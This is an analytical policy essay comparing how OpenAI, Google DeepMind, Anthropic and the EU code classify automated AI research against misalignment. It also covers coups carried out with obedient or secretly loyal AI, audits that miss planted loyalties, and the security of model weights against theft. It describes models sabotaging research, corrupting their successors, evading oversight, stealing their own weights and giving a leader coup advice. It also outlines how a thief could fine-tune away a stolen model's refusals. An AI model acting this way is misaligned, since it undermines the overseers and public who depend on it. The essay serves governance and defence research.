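OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It justifies the self-improvement category by "new challenges for human control of AI systems". People could lose control because a model resists them, which would be misalignment, or because research moves too fast for them to follow, even if every model would stop when asked. The justification covers both cases, so it does not settle whether the category duplicates the tracking of misalignment risk.

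OpenAI's Critical threshold is far above its High threshold. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical requires a superhuman research scientist or the sustained fivefold speed-up described earlier. A company could reach High while its staff still chose every project and reviewed every result.

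OpenAI also requires a capability to meet five criteria before tracking it. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. A danger is "net new" if existing tools could not already cause the same harm at a similar scale and cost. This does not rule out duplicate categories, because two categories could both meet the criterion and still cover the same danger. Karnofsky's criterion for tripwires has the same weakness.

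OpenAI puts most misaligned behaviour in a separate list of research categories, for dangers it considers less well understood or not yet ready to track. The list contains sandbagging, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, and nuclear and radiological risks, and none of these has a threshold that would make OpenAI add safeguards. The duplication argument applies only to a framework that already tracks misalignment, and OpenAI's does not. If OpenAI removed self-improvement because misalignment was supposedly covered elsewhere, it would have no tracked category for either.

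*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, lists the safeguards that each High threshold triggers. High capability in biology or chemistry requires security controls and protection against misuse. High capability in cybersecurity requires both of these and, "probably", safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model internally on a large scale. Surprisingly, High capability in self-improvement requires only security controls, which protect the model from theft.

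OpenAI therefore attached its misalignment safeguards to hacking, not to AI research. A plausible reason is that a misaligned model is harder to contain if it can hack. But a misaligned model that writes training data might corrupt a successor without escaping containment, even if it is poor at hacking. At the High level, OpenAI's safeguards would not have addressed that risk unless the model was also a capable hacker.

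In the spring of 2025, Anthropic wrote that theft was generally not relevant to the threats behind its lower research threshold, whereas OpenAI's lower threshold for self-improvement triggered protection against theft. The two thresholds differed in level, but both concerned AI that does the work of fairly ordinary technical staff. If misalignment were obviously the only danger of automated research, the two companies would probably have chosen more similar safeguards.

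Stein-Perlman also objects that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities, beyond halting further development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. A halt would protect against both misaligned models and model theft, so the framework doesn't indicate which danger OpenAI considered greater at that level. Leaving the safeguards unspecified also meant that OpenAI would have to design them when it was under the most pressure to continue.

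### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

That pressure came from hacking in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July, and evidence emerged that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August the company was preparing another version of its framework. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated the model as Critical on 1 September but still linked to the framework of April 2025.

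By November OpenAI had changed its practice and was reviewing safety at every stage, from training to internal use to release, and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. These measures depend on a model's stage of development and what it can access, not on its score on a test of research ability.

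Both Anthropic and OpenAI thus came to address misalignment without relying on a research threshold. This makes the threshold less useful as a trigger for misalignment safeguards, and the categories no longer overlap in this respect. Computing overhead is still a reason to keep some kind of trigger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent, and a company may not want to add that much for every small model it trains.

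In OpenAI's later account of self-improvement, people lose control first and misalignment follows. In a September 2026 post, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company described AI advancing faster than people can understand or supervise, until they lose practical control over how developers build it. OpenAI wrote that AI could then become "more dangerous, less aligned". Karnofsky's case is similar: well-behaved models build a misaligned successor by mistake.

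OpenAI added that any decision to proceed with fully autonomous self-improvement should depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as human control. Alignment tests cannot provide those choices, because the public might object to OpenAI deciding alone even if every model were aligned with OpenAI's wishes.

### Google DeepMind's combined section

Google DeepMind has classified automated research in several ways. Its first framework, in May 2024, listed research beside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, and had no domain for misalignment. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the second, from February 2025, as dealing with misuse and deceptive alignment. Automated research came under misuse, because people might use models capable of it to speed up AI progress and obtain or spread other powerful models unsafely. Deceptive alignment had its own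 levels, which measured instrumental reasoning.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, moved automated research out of the misuse domain, so that misuse, automated research and misalignment were three separate domains. The misalignment domain was the least developed. The framework called that domain's levels exploratory and illustrative, and gave no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

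*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced that version, already connected misalignment with AI research automation. Its passage on misalignment introduced further protocols for the research thresholds and extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reached them. The company had begun to treat misalignment as mattering most once models reached those thresholds.

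Google DeepMind merged the two risks in April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers them in one section, "Machine Learning R&D and Misalignment", which has two tiers. The lower tier has a single level, for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its own setting, and get round basic oversight, well enough that Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company then assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards if needed, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk internal uses. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

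The higher tier consists of two research levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has substantially accelerated from its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind describes these as the levels at which misalignment, misuse and structural risks may become severe. Its glossary doesn't define "structural risks", but the phrase usually refers to harm from the way AI changes society, even if no single user or model intends it. For example, research could move faster than governments can regulate it.

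Google DeepMind can judge from its own experience whether a model has reached the research levels. For weapons, outsiders may work harder than a developer's testers to draw out a model's abilities. Google DeepMind does not expect any outsider to work significantly harder on AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what the models can do. Much of this evidence comes late, so the company relies on earlier alert thresholds for warning.

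Google DeepMind did the opposite of what the duplication argument recommends, even though the merger seems at first to support that argument. It kept its research thresholds and made them the more serious ones. It replaced the thresholds specific to misalignment with a single level in a tier for "significant but not severe" harm. The company's stated reason, which is also broader than the argument allows, is that research ability could reduce society's overall capacity to manage AI risks, which could lead to severe harm through misalignment, misuse or structural change.

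Google DeepMind's new combined section creates its own gap. Suppose a government relies on a model to run a power grid, and the model is a mediocre researcher but excellent at concealment. The misalignment row in Anthropic's policy could apply in full, since it explicitly covers government and other high-stakes uses. Under Google DeepMind's section, the model would reach only the lower tier, however much damage it could do to the grid. The merger makes sense if misalignment becomes severe mainly in models that can also do AI research. This differs from the duplication argument, in which automated research is dangerous mainly because models may be misaligned.

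The combined section uses one process for both tiers. The usual review before release also applies before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. For the research levels, the company adds a safety case and recommends stronger security. It says the stronger security is largely meant to address what a thief could do with the weights.

Google DeepMind does not ask for an argument, as Anthropic does, that the company's own leaders could not misuse its models. Its closest equivalent is a security measure that could prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. In its section on misuse, Google DeepMind says that ordinary controls such as background checks already address the risk from insiders. A background check might identify a spy, but it would reveal little about how the company's chief executive would use a sudden lead in AI.

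### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

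The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, not as a separate risk. It lists both misalignment and AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI among the ways people could lose control, but does not treat either as a version of the other.

The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This excludes a small group using obedient models to seize power, because the group could still direct the models. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, so a developer could identify that danger, but only on its own initiative.

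OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four dangers but none for self-improvement, which the company's Preparedness Framework tracks as a separate category. Because one company can classify the same capability differently in two documents, the number of categories is weak evidence of how many dangers a developer believes there are. The safeguards and reasons attached to each category are better evidence.

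### The three tests applied to the frameworks

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold comes closest to duplicating a misalignment category under the three tests, because its safeguards and its stated threat both concerned sabotage by models. The later texts either describe or allow for at least one way automated research could cause harm without a misaligned model.

| Text | Same measurements? | Same safeguards? | Same paths to harm? |
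|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | No: research ability, not goals | Largely: a case about misalignment | Largely: sabotage by models |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | No: replacement of staff or pace of progress, against access and concealment | Partly: one of three required arguments | Partly: theft and malicious insiders are separate |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No: misalignment has no tracked threshold | No: security controls at High, with misalignment safeguards under hacking | Unclear: "human control" covers both |
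| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No: research ability, against stealth | Largely: a shared process, with stricter demands for research | Partly: misuse and structural risks are included |
| EU code (2025) | No: research is a capability, misalignment a propensity | Largely: both come under loss of control | Partly: two possible causes of one risk |

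## Concentration of power when the models are aligned

Even if every model is aligned, the few people who direct an AI workforce could use it to gain power that nobody else can check. The case for this danger rests on scenario analysis, in which researchers describe a chain of events and ask whether each event could lead to the next. A good scenario shows that a path is plausible, but not how likely it is. Adding detail can make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added step is another point where events could turn out differently.

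### From automated research to unchecked power

Today, the head of an AI company can't build a leading model without engineers to write the training code, prepare the data and test the results, and any of them can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who sees a plan to misuse a model has a 3% chance of exposing it. The chance that everyone stays silent is then about 5% if 100 people see the plan and about 86% if five do. With five people, it would probably be higher in practice, because a leader would choose them for their loyalty.

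An AI company that automates its research no longer needs most of its staff. A few people can then run the company through AI systems that do as they ask. They also need a large lead over everyone else to threaten anyone outside the company.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research primer on models that companies use internally, gives an example in which AI does much of the research and so raises the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to ninefold, doubling the pace of progress. A rival that started level and continued at the old pace would fall another year behind each year.

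But the rival would probably automate its research too. If it did so six months after the leader, it would stay three months behind while both kept the new pace. The lead would keep growing only if rivals were slow to automate or if each new model sped up research further. Stix and colleagues describe such a feedback loop as possible, and the scenario depends heavily on it.

The scenario also depends on existing checks failing. Outsiders can often tell that a company is making rapid progress because it builds data centres or releases better products. They might not notice progress from software alone in a model that the company kept to itself. Regulators would investigate more slowly than an AI workforce could act, and a strike would have little effect on a company with hardly any staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that current rules require little disclosure about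 models in internal use, since most obligations begin when a company releases a model.

This failure is avoidable. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read to cover a company's use of its own models. The EU's AI Act, for instance, refers to supplying a system for one's own use. Other industries already accept checks before a product goes on sale. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical in the United States must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that it poses no unreasonable risk. Governments could require similar checks for internal AI models if they acted before one company's lead grew too large.

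### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the scenario furthest. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use it for a coup. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. AI that replaced these people would remove that limit on their power.

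Davidson and his co-authors name three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers or officials with AI systems that obey only him, and a company head could do the same with researchers.
- **Hidden loyalty.** AI systems could appear to serve the public or the law while secretly working for one person or group.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into military systems.

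They illustrate all three with a fictional story set in 2030. The US government gathers the country's leading AI development into one project under a director, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. On the advice of an AI system that only he can use, he makes every future system secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers miss the loyalty because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. The military deploys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

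A misalignment category would give no warning for much of this story. When Reeves replaces his researchers, the new systems do exactly what the project's director wants, so they could pass any test of whether they follow instructions. Tests of a model's goals also do not show who is allowed to use it. Alignment auditors could find something only once the systems were hiding an aim from the people who relied on them. By then, Reeves has no human staff left to report him, and he has better AI than the auditors do.

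An automation threshold could give an earlier warning, because it marks roughly the point at which Reeves can do without his researchers. But it would not help with every coup. A president could buy obedient military robots from a company whose research was still done mostly by people. Davidson and his co-authors note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, when those troops could stop the rest of the army from intervening. To cover this danger fully, a framework would need to track AI's military uses as well as its research ability.

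The safeguards they propose include auditing for secret loyalties, monitoring what AI systems do, being open about their capabilities, and securing training against tampering by insiders. These would also help against misaligned AI. Someone who seizes power with AI also has to trust the AI, since most people would oppose him and he could not easily use them to check it. A coup attempt could therefore also give misaligned models an opening. This overlap is good evidence for the duplication argument under the safeguards test, and a developer could reasonably have one team build many of these protections.

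But a leader who controlled the safeguards could remove many of them on the way to power, as Davidson and his co-authors accept. They answer that nobody inside a company can unilaterally cancel government oversight, and that other protections are harder to remove once they work well and have wide support. They also argue that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards could help by preventing one from arising.

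### Hidden loyalties and alignment audits

In Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this. The loyalty might affect one planned action in a rare situation, or the model might judge for itself when and how to help that actor.

Whether a model with a secret loyalty is misaligned depends on who counts as its developer. A chief executive who adds the loyalty gets the model he intended, but his board and the company's customers would reject it. Alignment auditors look for hidden aims whatever their source. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, to test auditing methods. The post *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*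 opens with a natural reaction to the danger, that safety researchers have worried about AI with hidden goals for a decade.

The duplication argument is therefore strong for hidden loyalties, since adding an automation threshold would not by itself make anyone better at finding them.

Secret loyalties still differ from accidental misalignment in a way that helps auditors. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, point out that a secret loyalty serves a specific person or organisation, whereas accidental misalignment need not. Auditors could therefore start by checking, for example, whether a model treats its company's chief executive differently from the head of a rival.

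So far, the advantage looks small. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that auditors who could only question a model mostly missed a planted loyalty, even when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data did find signs of it. UNU describes another exercise in which a team without access to a model's training data or inner workings also failed to identify its hidden objective.

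Auditors therefore need access that the company's leaders control. This is a serious weakness if the leaders are the suspects, and automated research would make it worse. The AI workforce would prepare the training data, so a leader could order it to hide the relevant records. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a worst case in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research and alter their own training process so that their successors share the loyalty. A misaligned model could corrupt its successors in the same way, but secret loyalty starts with a person's decision.

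A loyalty that a developer openly states calls for different protections, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with it. They also report that one publicly deployed model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows how a model can favour one person in practice, though not that anyone planned to seize power. Users can notice such behaviour in a product and complain or switch to a competitor, but they can't do this with a model that is only used inside the company.

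### Concentration without a plan

A company could also concentrate power without anyone intending to. Skilled engineers may cost far more than AI systems that do the same work, and an automated process runs more slowly if people check each step. A company that kept its engineers might lose to a rival that replaced them, and its shareholders might object to the expense. The company could also give the important work to AI without dismissing anyone, and leave the staff with the rest.

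Eventually, only a few research directors, executives and government officials might understand what the company was doing. If AI also kept the logs and wrote the incident reports, the board, auditors and regulators would depend on information that those few people controlled. Ordinary corporate reluctance to share bad news could keep these overseers uninformed, even if nobody lied to them.

Even if the people at the top of the company meant well, they might then lose their power to someone worse. One person is easier to bribe or threaten than a whole department. A government could also take over an automated company more easily, because the employees could no longer stop the work by walking out.

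They would also hear fewer objections. Suppose a chief executive sincerely but wrongly believes he has found the right values for a superhuman model. Today his researchers might persuade him to reconsider, but later he might discuss the decision only with AI assistants that tend to agree with him.

Stix and colleagues describe a similar drift outside the company. A government might come to rely on a company's models for strategic work, until whoever controlled the models held much of the government's real power. Inside the company, an executive and a few trusted researchers might get unrestricted access to the newest model, use it for ordinary business at first, and gradually turn it to their own ends. Corporate abuse usually requires help from other people and leaves a paper trail, but an AI workforce could do the same work with less human help and fewer records.

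There are good reasons to doubt that automation must have this effect. Companies sometimes hire more workers when tools make them more productive, at least until the tools can do the whole job. This protection may not last long in AI research, because adding people to a problem often brings diminishing returns. But companies could choose to keep people in charge of supervision and assign some AI systems to audit decisions and warn the board. An automated company that did this might be better supervised than companies are today. The scenario therefore depends on companies choosing speed and savings over supervision.

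Alignment testing covers little of this problem, as the recommendations of Stix and colleagues show. They want companies to test for and control scheming models, meaning models that secretly pursue their own goals. They also want rules on who may use internal models and for what, a board to oversee that use, information for selected staff and government agencies, and emergency plans made with governments. Only the measures against scheming assume that the models might be misaligned, so a company with perfectly aligned models would still have reason to adopt the others.

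### Concentration of power as misuse

When a leader uses an obedient model to seize power, the leader does the harm and the model is the tool. A defender of the duplication argument could call this misuse, which safety frameworks already cover. Google DeepMind once listed automated research under misuse for a similar reason.

Existing misuse categories mostly concern customers or thieves who might use a company's models for weapons or hacking. The company itself runs the safeguards, such as blocking dangerous answers and closing suspicious accounts, so a chief executive might be able to switch them off for himself. Anthropic's policy addresses this gap in its row for automated research, which requires an argument about malicious insiders.

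A developer could instead write a misuse category that covers its own leaders. The category might require several people to approve access to a new model and let an outside body inspect the records. This would be sensible, and it would refute the claim that concentration of power needs an automation category, but it would not show that tracking misalignment covers the danger. The developer would also still need to know when its AI had become good enough at research to replace the people who act as a check.

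Whether a use counts as misuse also depends on whom the model is aligned to. If it is aligned to its user, an executive who orders it to plan a coup is clearly misusing it. If it is aligned to the company and the board approves the plan, the company would consider this authorised, although the law or the public would not. In the case without a plan, nobody gives an order that a misuse safeguard could block, because the executives only ask the model to automate another department, which it does well.

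### Whether an aligned model would refuse

Another objection is that a properly aligned model would refuse to help with a coup. A model that went along with one would then be misaligned, and a misalignment category would cover the danger after all. This works for some meanings of "aligned" but not for others:

| Model aligned to | Order to help with an illegal coup | Lawful plan that weakens checks on the leader | Replacing staff to save money |
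|---|---|---|---|
| Its user | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Its developer | Depends on who speaks for the company | Complies if the company approves | Complies |
| The law | Refuses if it recognises the coup | Complies | Complies |
| Humanity | Refuses if it recognises the coup | Might refuse | Probably complies |

Alignment to the law protects less in a new field, where the law may not yet forbid much. A model aligned to humanity would have to judge which uses of power were legitimate. It would probably judge replacing staff to be legitimate, since each replacement looks like normal business and the danger comes from all of them together.

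Boaz Barak's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives several reasons not to rely on a model's character to prevent concentration of power. Barak, a computer scientist who writes that his opinions are not those of OpenAI or Harvard, calls that approach "doomed to fail".

One of his reasons is that a model often lacks the context to recognise a power grab. A model working on a classified project might have access only to its task, whereas a human employee can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour. A leader could also divide a plot into harmless-looking pieces so that no copy of the model would recognise a coup. For example, the leader could ask one copy to reorganise the company's access permissions and another to improve a drone's navigation.

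Barak also expects military and intelligence users to demand models that follow clear, predictable rules and refuse less often. To test how dangerous a model's abilities are, developers sometimes train a version that refuses nothing. A company leader with access to that version could use it for tasks the public version would refuse. Developers could reduce this risk by making such versions only for particular tests and deleting them afterwards.

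His other reason is that he doesn't want models to have the freedom they would need to stop a power grab. He thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures of secret US surveillance improved civil liberties, but he would not want an AI system to decide for itself to leak classified information. He considers it undemocratic for a company to design models that could make that decision. A model that resisted its operators for the good of humanity might also be wrong about what was good, and its operators would find it hard to correct.

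Safety frameworks generally share this preference for models that people can direct and shut down. How well the duplication argument holds depends on what "aligned" means. If it means obedient, tracking misalignment does little to stop a leader whom the models obey. Tracking could cover much more of the danger if "aligned" means loyal to humanity, but developers would then have to build and test for a kind of independence that their frameworks currently treat as a warning sign.

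Barak would instead give strong AI to the institutions that oversee the powerful. He worries that legislatures and courts are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch, and so might not keep up with a government that uses AI to act faster. An AI monitor could read every document in a large file, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, which might make it safer to give it access to secrets. He also wants journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models. These measures could limit a leader's power whatever values the leader's models had, provided that the monitors were trustworthy and the leader could not shut them out.

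### When restricting access makes the danger worse

Barak describes a tension between controlling strong AI and giving more people access to it. Restricting access to the best models is a common safety measure that can keep them from terrorists and hackers, but it also gives the companies and governments that still have them a larger advantage over everyone else.

He imagines how this could go wrong. People blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the construction of data centres, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government blocks the general release of new models. The best models are now used only for national security and for AI research inside the companies. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme of its own. Each country fears what the other has built, until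 one of them believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

No model in this story has to be misaligned, although Barak adds that one or two unauthorised actions by internal models might add to the rumours. The story shows that a reasonable response to one danger could increase another, but like the one about Reeves, it is not a forecast.

The same thing could happen on a smaller scale under a safety framework. Suppose a company finds signs of deception in a new model, so it cancels the release but keeps using the model for its own research under close monitoring. The public is safer from the model, which would count as an improvement under a framework that tracked only misalignment. But the company now has a tool that nobody else can use or examine. If it published the model's weights instead, it would give up its exclusive advantage, but it could not recall the model if it did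 turn out to be deceptive.

Barak rejects the idea that a model can be too dangerous for the public but safe enough for a company's internal research. He argues that training a successor is among the riskiest uses of AI, so a company that trusts its safeguards for that should also be able to build adequate safeguards for public use. Millions of users might also notice failures that a few insiders would miss. But hostile users attack a public model in ways that a company's own researchers usually do not. Barak acknowledges this difference, but his argument gives it too little weight. He does accept restrictions that target a specific, measurable risk. He says he does not represent the views of OpenAI, which earns money from wide access to its models.

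Some safeguards avoid the conflict. Independent auditors with access to the training data could look for hidden goals and report who was using a model and for what. A company could stop using a suspect model for internal research as well as withhold it from release, so that it gained no exclusive advantage while it investigated. A single category could therefore cover both dangers, as long as the developer checked how each safeguard affected both the risk from the model and the balance of power, which a test for misalignment does not measure.

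## Security that falls behind faster AI progress

An aligned model that nobody inside the company abuses can still be dangerous if someone steals its weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the thief would then need only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Training a model from scratch costs far more, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

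A stolen copy of a model runs without the filters, monitoring and account bans that the developer applies to its released models. The copy still has the model's safety training, but the thief can undo this with further training. For example, the thief could collect requests that the model refuses, write helpful answers to them, and train the copy on those answers until it stops refusing. The developer ran its alignment tests on the original model, so the results don't show how the retrained copy will behave.

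The harm from most stolen models depends on what they can already do, but a thief who steals an automated researcher can use it to build stronger models. Building them takes a lot of computing power, so the most likely thieves are governments and rival companies rather than terrorists.

### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

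| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
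| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no network connection to the outside, except for models in production, and eight layers |

RAND's security levels 4 and 5 differ partly in how much the attacker wants the model weights. RAND describes level 4 attacks as operations that the top states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while level 5 covers the handful of operations they care about most. A company's security can therefore become inadequate just because its models have become more valuable.

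Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success (an invented figure), 50 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

The higher security levels make research harder. Some of RAND's experts thought a company could secure its weights only by limiting access to a few dozen people at most, though others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Such a limit would also suit a leader who wanted exclusive control. At level 4, a company has to build critical protections into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that some of the work needed to reach it might take years.

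The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore based on informed judgement about what would work rather than on test results.

### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for automated research than for any of its misuse thresholds. For models that help with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This is RAND's level 2 with added protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as dedicated insider-risk teams and staff who can respond to a break-in at any hour.

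It gives a different reason for each misuse threshold. The people a model would most help to make weapons probably lack the skill to steal it. States might want a model that is good at hacking, but defenders could respond by automating their own work. Manipulation would probably do harm slowly enough for society to react.

Google DeepMind recommends security level 3 once its models have substantially accelerated AI progress, because a thief could use them to develop stronger models and other dangerous capabilities. This could weaken society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it, perhaps for a long time. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 once a model can fully automate AI development. A thief with enough computing power could then quickly develop AI far more capable than the other thresholds describe, and there might be no effective defence against it.

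These reasons apply even if the original model is perfectly aligned. Google DeepMind adds that the same security would help stop a model from stealing itself, which is the part of the problem that concerns misalignment.

Google DeepMind stops at security level 3 for accelerated research because it expects the acceleration to come from whole systems of models built into a company's workflows. Someone who stole only the weights would lack the code that assigns work to the agents, the tools they use and the records of past experiments. Google DeepMind concludes that the weights alone matter less, which is a reason to avoid security measures that would slow its own research considerably.

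This is a good reason to expect a delay before a thief could match the developer, but the delay might be short. A thief who stole the weights might also take the code, and the stolen model could help rebuild anything still missing. The rest of the system may also be harder to protect than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that technical know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and that some of it can leak through a brief chat or a glimpse of a screen.

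Google DeepMind may also accept less than the recommended security level, for example if its security matches that of other developers with similar models. The argument for this is sensible, because if three of four companies reached level 4 and the fourth stayed at level 2, a thief would steal a model from the fourth. But if all four fell behind, each could cite the others' security to justify its own.

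### How faster progress creates a gap

Suppose a company starts a 24-month security programme designed to protect the models it expects to have in 24 months. On the same day, AI progress doubles in speed. The company will now have those models in 12 months, so the programme would need to finish by then to protect them. By the time it finishes in 24 months, the company will have models that would have taken 48 months to reach at the old pace.

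Suppose the company was also 30 months away from a fully automated researcher at the former pace. Its security would have been ready six months before the researcher. At double the pace, the researcher would arrive after 15 months, nine months before the security was ready. The company would have to either stop using the model for those nine months or run it with security designed for a weaker model. At five times the pace, the researcher would arrive after six months and the gap would be 18 months.

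The company could use an automation threshold to decide when to start the programme, but only if the threshold is reached early enough. In this example, a threshold set at doubled progress would be reached too late.

### Anthropic's requirements and plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised Anthropic's security requirements for coming too late to address the threat from automated research. The company's current policy, which recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4 for models that meet its research threshold, is open to a similar objection. A model that made AI progress 1.5 times as fast would already be well worth stealing, but it would not meet the threshold on pace alone, because the pace would have to double.

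Level 4 may also be too low. Anthropic wants developers to make an argument that covers thieves backed by a leading state. RAND's level 4 is meant to protect against a state's standard operations, but stealing a model that automates AI research would obviously be a top priority. However, Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers could plan for weaker thieves if rival states joined one.

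Anthropic can partly answer the criticism about timing, because it can declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, as Zinner reports it did in November 2026. A forecast gives the company some warning, but perhaps not enough. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, sets a target of 1 July 2027 for a broad effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering, but also says that the company's models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027.

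Anthropic has also funded what it calls "moonshot" security research. One project simulates the company's work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier roadmap versions, records that the company postponed the first phase from May to September 2026 so that staff could harden its existing systems. By then the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

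By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much this security would slow its work, although it had not focused on physical protection. It planned to start running some models in isolation soon. A second project produced a prototype that checks whether a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This check could reveal that someone had replaced or altered a model, but it would not stop a thief from copying one.

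### What security developers have now

Developers do not publicly state which RAND security level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting model weights, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, which would fail RAND's level 2. Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels but does not say which one the company meets.

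Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives the clearest recent evidence. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security content, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet meet that higher standard. In RAND's terms, Anthropic is aiming roughly for level 3 without its full protection against insiders, short of the level 4 it recommends for automated research. This is Anthropic's own account of whom it hopes to stop, and it does not prove that the protections would work.

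The report lists ten protections, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. The limit helps because a large model's weights can fill terabytes. Copying a two-terabyte file at 10 megabits per second would take more than 18 days, which would give the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts called such limits very useful, while others said they would do little except obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic also redacted its caveats about six of the ten protections, so outsiders cannot tell which ones have known weaknesses.

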